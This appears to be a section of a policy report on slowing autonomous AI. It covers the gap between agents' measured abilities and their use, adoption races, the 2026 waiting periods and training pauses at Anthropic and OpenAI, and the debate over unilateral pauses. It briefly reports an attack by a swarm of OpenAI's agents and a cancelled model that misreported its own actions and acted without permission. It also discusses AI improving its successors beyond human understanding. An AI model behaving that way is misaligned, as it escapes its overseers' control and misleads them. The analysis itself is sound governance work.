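Anthropic illustrates the gap with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. It warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon is based on how long tasks take skilled people, while a turn's length is the time the AI spends working. METR's tests also have no user to answer questions and no real-world consequences, whereas a Claude Code turn ends whenever the agent stops to consult someone.

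The difference in units is large enough to account for the whole gap. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers 4.9 hours of human work, about the same as its time horizon. In their longest turns, people would then be using nearly all the autonomy that the model could handle with a 50% success rate.

Anthropic has better evidence for the overhang. The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas they might have jumped with each new model if ability were the only limit. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic was improving the product throughout this period, which could explain part of both trends.

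If the overhang is real, a delay policy that modestly limited autonomy would have little effect on users, because they already choose to give coding assistants less autonomy than they could. But the unused autonomy could come into use very quickly if a popular product changed its default settings.

### From tools that read to tools that act

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, looked for similar changes across the industry. He studied 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, all of which use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting a model to other software. He used a language model to sort them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with 81% of these labels.

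Action tools rose from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. The totals for the whole period suggest that users drove the increase more than the developers who publish the tools.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
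| Action | 36% | 65% |

Developers published more tools for reading than for acting, but people mostly downloaded the ones that act. The most popular tools increasingly let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to regulate by purpose because an agent can use a browser for almost anything, whereas a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk.

The size of the shift is uncertain. The standard was new in November 2024, so the starting share is based on very few downloads. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, the small programs that package the tools, and he had to count each download as one use of every tool in the package. Developers may also download a tool just to try it. Software work made up 90% of server downloads, so the data provide little evidence about agents in hospitals or law firms. One exception is finance,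 where the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

AI is also helping to build these tools. In January 2025, 6% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance in their first month, and by February 2026 the share was 62%. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, argues that a capable tool asked for the best plan to achieve a goal will probably suggest using the most powerful resource available, the AI itself. Programmers started using AI without a tool suggesting it, but the result is similar. Better coding assistants make it easier to connect agents to other systems, so progress in assistive AI also advances autonomous AI.

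### Adoption races

Demand can also come from fear of competitors. OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (2023) warned of "adoption races", in which companies or governments adopt agents before checking that they are reliable. The danger is greatest when an agent usually succeeds but fails in rare, important cases, because people under pressure can easily overlook them.

OpenAI's example was a coding agent that writes new features quickly but occasionally leaves a serious security flaw. If one company uses it without supervision, its rivals may feel they have to do the same or lose customers. They would then all have vulnerable software, even if each would have preferred to go slower.

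To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose that a firm that skips human review takes business worth 5 from a rival that keeps it, and that any firm that skips review loses 3 to security flaws. The table gives the result for one firm.

| | Rival reviews the code | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews the code | 0 | −5 |
| Firm skips review | +2 | −3 |

The firm does better by skipping review whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both end up at −3, when they would have had 0 if both reviewed. The race stops only if flaws cost a firm that skips review more than the business it gains, which here means more than 5. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes could raise the cost that far, and so could customers who refuse to buy unreviewed software.

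There are signs of a race to adopt agents. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta's internal documents set a target for some groups to have agents assist with 55% of code changes in the fourth quarter of 2025. The target was for how much agents were used rather than what they achieved, which suggests that managers were worried about falling behind. Evidence that large companies have stopped reviewing agents' code is harder to find. Google says its developers still review AI-generated code.

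### Why organisations move more slowly

Google DeepMind uses AI to write most of its production code but delegates few code changes to it entirely. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the laboratory's AI research, and found that people remained involved even where AI was taking over parts of the work. According to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also reports that the share of changes staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

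Two measurements give a sense of the possible speeds but are too few for a forecast. If the share of changes that agents handle alone keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach half in spring 2030. If it instead keeps doubling about every seven and a half months, it will reach half around the end of 2027. Even the faster rate is half as fast as the recent growth in time horizons.

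Some of the changes in the 88% needed a person because the agent couldn't do the work. Argon solved only about half the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests, and people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong. The figure therefore shows that full delegation is rare, but not that people are reluctant to delegate.

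DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. He credited self-improvement with the recent leap in DeepMind's models' abilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). He also said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control. Both statements are compatible with the October figures, since AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct most of it.

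Other organisations limit their agents' autonomy. In a survey Stein cites, 68% of people who build and run agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The early peak in ChatGPT Agent's use suggests that computer-operating agents also had trouble keeping ordinary customers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on those abilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

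A programmer can check a coding agent's work by running the code. When Anthropic sorted the actions of its customers' agents by field, software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field had more than a few percent. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so demand for autonomy will probably grow more slowly there than it has among programmers.

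Organisations that are slow to adopt agents provide some of the delay that advocates want, without any new rule. The delay is shortest inside AI companies, where most of the work is coding, the staff understand agents well and a competitor may be weeks away. Anthropic went from writing almost all its code by hand to having Claude write most of it in about 15 months. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as a hospital taking ten years to trust an agent, does not postpone a danger that begins inside an AI company.

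### Where demand breaks through first

A delay can apply at three points, and demand weakens the limits on use first. Removing those limits doesn't require anyone to build or release anything, and the person annoyed by approval requests can often turn them off. Developers then have a reason to relax the approvals too. Anthropic had an automated check ready before it let its browser agent act without asking each time, but a less patient company could change the default without one.

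A delay at release lasts until a competitor offers the missing product, as Perplexity, OpenAI and OpenClaw's creator each did within months of more cautious developers. A delay in training should last longest, because users can't train a leading model themselves. Demand can influence the decision to delay training only through the developer's revenue and its staff, but the staff are among the keenest users, as OpenAI found when it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. A few executives could end a delay in training with a single decision, whereas limits on use tend to weaken gradually, one user at a time.

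Limits on use would probably last longer if they interfered less with users' work. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, because it expects such rules to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents, but its users' behaviour supports the conclusion. Anthropic also estimates that 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that needed approval only for those would interrupt its user about once every 125 actions. Claude made these classifications too, often without seeing what happened after the action, so the true share could be higher.

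Whether an approval step stays in place also depends on who controls it. A programmer working alone can switch it off at any time. An employer can require a second person to review each change before release, as Google does, and an employee in a hurry can't remove that requirement alone. The employer may still drop it under competitive pressure, but someone accountable for the result would have to make that decision.

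## The 2026 waiting periods for AI that improves AI

Like other employers, AI companies can decide what their staff do with a new agent. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, though its staff can still use the model for other work. No one has come closer to delaying one autonomous use of AI while the others continue.

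### Restricting the AI that does AI research

In a short research note, Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argues for singling out the use of AI to improve AI. Several people have proposed an international project that would carry out all AI training above a certain amount of computing power. Forethought objects that this would delay AI that could help people cope with rapid change, as well as the AI that causes it.

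Forethought considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying AI capability. Once AI can do all of that research, each improvement brings the next one sooner. There might then be very little time between AI that is easy to control and superintelligence, and a small lead over a rival could become decisive. The international project's monopoly would therefore cover only large training runs that aim to automate machine-learning research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

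Companies could train large models for any other purpose. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI that forecasts events, analyses policy, teaches decision-makers about new technology or finds agreements that benefit both sides. Most of this is assistive, because a person reads the forecast or draft treaty and decides what to do. A country might want its rival to have a good negotiating assistant, since both have to accept a deal. Acemoglu's worry about bargaining agents that never give way doesn't apply to such an assistant.

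Forethought thinks the restriction would be enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could work inside those companies, and the companies could still make large profits from permitted AI. The law wouldn't need a perfect definition of the prohibited ability, just as laws against financial fraud don't list every possible fraud. But outsiders might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, and one reader of the note doubted that anyone could clearly define AI that does AI research.

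That line is especially hard to draw around coding agents, because a model that can write and test ordinary software can do much of the engineering in AI research. A ban on training such models would probably remove the most popular agents from the market. A waiting period avoids this difficulty because it restricts how a company uses a finished model rather than what the model can do.

### The calls for a slowdown

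In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 it was more cautious. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expected AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028 "in tandem" with its researchers. They also wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. But an automated AI researcher was still one of the company's three main goals.

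OpenAI slowed its training in August. It cited the July attack by a swarm of its own agents and early signs that its Astra model might reach a critical level of hacking ability, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on models it planned to release while it tightened security in its research environments, ran more exercises in which testers attacked its systems, and expanded its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the largest planned training run remained on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety.

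Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Besides the July incident, he was worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
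2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. The supporters kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model ten days after the essay, within minutes of each other. An Anthropic manager explained that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

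OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a series of safety incidents. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the pause hurt its competitive position. A week after announcing the pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission.

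### How much AI speeds up Anthropic

The case for a waiting period depends on how much new models speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence, because METR's researchers had access to internal test scores, staff surveys and unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks of the kind that benchmarks measure.

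METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But it is confident that Anthropic's computing power for training did not start growing faster, which rules out one obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains in their own work. According to The Indian Express, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls, and METR found them hard to interpret. They may still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. The rest might include waiting for experiments to finish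 or for computing power to become available.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because it had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the analysis. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

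In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a company and its evaluators can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, a safeguard that starts only at that threshold may start late. A waiting period after every frontier model avoids this problem, although somebody still has to decide which models count as frontier.

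### The measures of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole. He defines full recursive self-improvement as a model building its successor, which builds the next one, without people taking part in the process or understanding it. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

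The proposed speed limit is a waiting period, and Häggström (2026) reproduces its wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic's version starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. It covers only research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, so staff can use the new model for safety and security work immediately. The table lists it alongside the other 2026 delays that have dates or lengths.

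| Measure | Length | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary waiting period | 14 days per frontier model | Using the new model to make later models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it substantially | The same use, for models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next model |
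| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer. It also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

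Some people doubted his motives. Freedom Bunker quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. The company had disclosed in October that it was postponing a training run by more than a month to protect the model from theft, so part of the delay was already under way for a more ordinary reason. This makes the delay weaker evidence that a company will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety alone. The security work is useful either way, since a thief who copied the model could ignore every waiting period.

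Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and companies would raise this limit as they became more confident in their safety methods. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards matched each new level of ability. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) notes that the proposal has few details and doesn't mention a role for government.

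OpenAI suggested setting the levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could allow much more capable agents, because a developer can improve an agent through reinforcement learning without making the underlying model much better at predicting text.

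### How much time a waiting period buys

Häggström, a mathematical statistician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculated how little the 14-day wait could achieve. He supposed that Anthropic would need six more generations of Claude to reach AI that it could no longer stop, and that nothing at all would progress during each wait. The delay is then

6 × 14 = 84 days

or less than three months. Häggström considered these assumptions generous, since fewer than six generations might be enough.

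For six generations, 84 days is an upper bound. Researchers don't stop working during the wait, because they still have the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research s₁ times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it s₂ times as fast. In a wait of w days, researchers complete an amount of work that would have taken them w × s₁/s₂ days with the new model. The time they lose is therefore

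w(1 − s₁/s₂)

Suppose the old model speeds up research 1.6 times and the new one 2.0 times. These figures are invented, because nobody has published such a comparison for two successive models, but they are within the range that METR considers plausible. A 14-day wait then delays progress by 2.8 days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 18 days. The next table adds two larger jumps between models.

| Speed-up with the old and new models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
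|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 2.0 | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 1.6 and 3.2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 1.6 and 16 | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

If each of Häggström's six generations made research 25% faster than the one before, the smallest of these proportional jumps, the 14-day waits would add about 17 days of delay in total instead of 84. Six 90-day waits would add 108 days.

A waiting period has more effect when the new model is much better than the old one, which is useful because people most need time to understand sudden large jumps. It also limits how often AI can help build its successor. If every model had to help build the next, and older models and people contributed almost nothing by comparison, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait would allow four. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compared the waiting period to a control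 rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits a 90-day wait fairly well, but 26 generations a year would still be far too many for people to follow.

Developers could also adapt to the rule. If each frontier model triggers a wait, a company has a reason to train fewer models with bigger improvements, which would give people less experience with the stages in between. Amodei's proposed law applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so another company might release a series of small updates and argue that none was significant. Regulators would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with the previous release.

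The same formula suggests that a legal waiting period would harm companies less than it seems to. Amodei wrote that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker concludes that a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up much of any laboratory's lead. But with speed-ups of 1.6 and 2.0, even a 90-day wait sets research back by only 18 days, a fifth of a three-month lead. The rule would still let the company sell the new model during the wait. American competitors would also have to wait, so the lost time would matter mainly against developers in other countries.

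Amodei also wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six 18-day waits would use up more than half of a six-month lead. Losing that lead would probably become a serious objection after several generations, especially if the waits grew longer, but it is a weak objection to trying the rule once or twice.

Postponing pretraining holds back more than a waiting period does, because nobody can use a model until it has been trained. At twice the earlier pace, six weeks of progress today is worth about twelve weeks before October 2025. Researchers will recover part of the lost time, since they can keep improving their training methods until January and then start with a better plan. If they recovered half of it, the delay would be three weeks, slightly more than the delay from the 90-day wait in the first row of the table.

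### What people can do in 14 days

The number of days lost doesn't fully measure a waiting period's value, because the wait is also meant to let people examine a model before it influences its successor. This benefit exists even if research doesn't slow. A model with a hidden flaw could do more damage by helping to design its successor's training than by making mistakes in a customer's spreadsheet, because the successor might inherit the flaw.

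Fourteen days is barely enough for the examination. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and that is only one test. Its investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is longer than a 60-day wait but shorter than a 90-day one. A useful wait would also need a rule for what happens if the examination goes badly. Amodei's proposal lets an agency extend the legal wait, whereas Anthropic's own version leaves the decision to Anthropic.

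The safety exemption lets researchers use the new model to help examine itself, which could let them get more done in 14 days. The benefit depends on how much of the company's effort goes into safety. In September, Anthropic said it had recently devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. If that share stays the same during the wait, the exemption gives the best model to only a small part of the company. A stricter version of the policy would also temporarily move computing power to safety work.

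The exemption also leaves a gap. An engineer who uses the new model to find out why training runs produce dishonest answers may also learn how to make training more efficient, and the company will still know this when it designs the next model. An evaluator inside the company could check which projects used the model, but would find it harder to tell where an idea came from.

### The argument about stopping alone

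While companies discussed delays of a few weeks, people worried about AI risk argued about whether a careful company should stop completely, even if its rivals carry on. The blogger Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in an essay opposing it. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition, which says that supporters want companies that take the danger seriously to stop, their employees to resign, and worried countries to restrict AI even if other countries don't.

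Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which people survive depend on Plan C. In Plan C, careful companies build powerful AI before careless ones do and use their lead to make it safe. This is impossible if the careful companies have already closed, so he wants people to campaign for Plan A without ruling out Plan C.

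Plan A includes proposals from *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* proposes a delay until 2040, which is far longer than the measures of November. Thirteen years is about 4,750 days, equal to more than 260 of Amodei's 90-day waits at 18 days of delay each. A delay of that length would need nearly every capable country to take part and some way for them to check on each other. Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander lists public awareness, better-informed politicians and verification technology as what Plan A needs most.

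Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A is best but unlikely and that many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He thinks the world should prepare for both plans, but isn't convinced that every person or group should. He also disagrees with Alexander about the effect of stopping. He thinks employees who resign from a leading laboratory and explain why make a pause more likely, and that every company that keeps racing uses up time others need. He expects moderate forms of SURA to help even if the world ends up with Plan C, though he isn't sure.

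A rough calculation with invented numbers shows where they differ. Suppose people have a 90% chance of surviving under a worldwide pause and a 50% chance under Plan C, and the pause has a 10% chance of happening. If a careful company stops, the chance of survival under Plan C falls to 40%. Stopping then improves the overall odds only if it raises the chance of a worldwide pause by more than 18 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one company. If Plan C instead offers a 20% chance of survival, falling to 18% if the company stops, the chance of a pause has to rise by only a little more than 2.5 points. This difference explains why people who think Plan C is nearly hopeless tend to favour stopping.

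Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rejects this way of deciding in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race for AI supremacy. In both, a group decides that it is the good side and should therefore build the dangerous technology first. Its rivals can reason the same way, and then everyone races. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would still make the world better if everyone copied them.

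This is a strong objection to treating Plan C as a general rule, but it doesn't settle what a company should do once its rivals are already racing. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said his first choice was a pause agreed by everyone and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a small step toward such an agreement by planning a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, as Mowshowitz reports.

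Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers a compromise in which a company could stop its frontier training for a limited time, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move its researchers to safety and product work. It would resume training if no other company paused. The company would not have to close, so Plan C would remain possible. Irving also points out that a promise to pause only if others do is harder to keep than it sounds, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

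The pauses of 2026 were small versions of Irving's proposal, and the response to them was mixed. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own strongest new models for a while. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though only vetted organisations could use Mythos, and announced its training delay three weeks later. Each company gave its own reasons for each pause, and neither said it was pausing because the other had. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A few weeks may be too short for others to notice a pause, decide to match it and change their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic also lost little by pausing, as both remained at the frontier.

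### Slowing research, slowing everything or slowing autonomy

None of these measures delays autonomous AI relative to assistive AI in general. They differ in what they hold back:

| Measure | Assistive AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's restriction | Governments encourage forecasting, advice and negotiation | Large training runs for AI that automates AI research need the international project |
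| Anthropic's waiting period | Waits only for capability research | Waits only for capability research |
| A pause in frontier training | No better models for any use | No better models for any use |
| Delaying autonomy alone | Continues to improve | Waits, whatever its purpose |

A general pause should cause less clawback than delaying autonomy alone, because models don't build up unused ability during the pause. But people also go without better assistants for as long as it lasts. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine and science, and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

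OpenAI's August pause was in one way closer to a delay of autonomy, because it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage that does most to turn a model into an agent, while other work continued. But OpenAI paused that stage because its research environments needed better security and monitoring, and it never proposed to keep improving assistants while delaying agents. Two weeks would also have been too short to show whether OpenAI could do that.

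Anthropic's waiting period depends on what the new model is used for, so it applies both to a researcher who asks the model for advice and to an agent that runs experiments overnight. It doesn't affect customers' agents, however independently they work. This choice makes sense for slowing research, because METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly by assisting people. A rule that stopped only autonomous research would have left most of the speedup in place.

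That may change soon. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would play a larger part, and an internal review at Anthropic found that Claude could lead about 26% of research and development tasks in September, up from none in February. "Leading" meant carrying out a complex task from beginning to end on simple instructions, under human supervision. No task was fully autonomous. Reporter.gr says Anthropic had a version of Claude grade the work on an outside company's scale, and people then checked the results.

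A company could test the delay of autonomy itself with a different waiting period. For the first 90 days, researchers could ask a new model for ideas, explanations and code, but could not let it lead a project. The company could then compare the pace of research and the number of errors with those of a team that had no such limit. The limit would slow research only slightly while most of the speed-up comes from assistance, and would matter more as the 26% grows. The company would still have to decide, task by task, when a researcher who accepts one suggestion after another has stopped leading the work.
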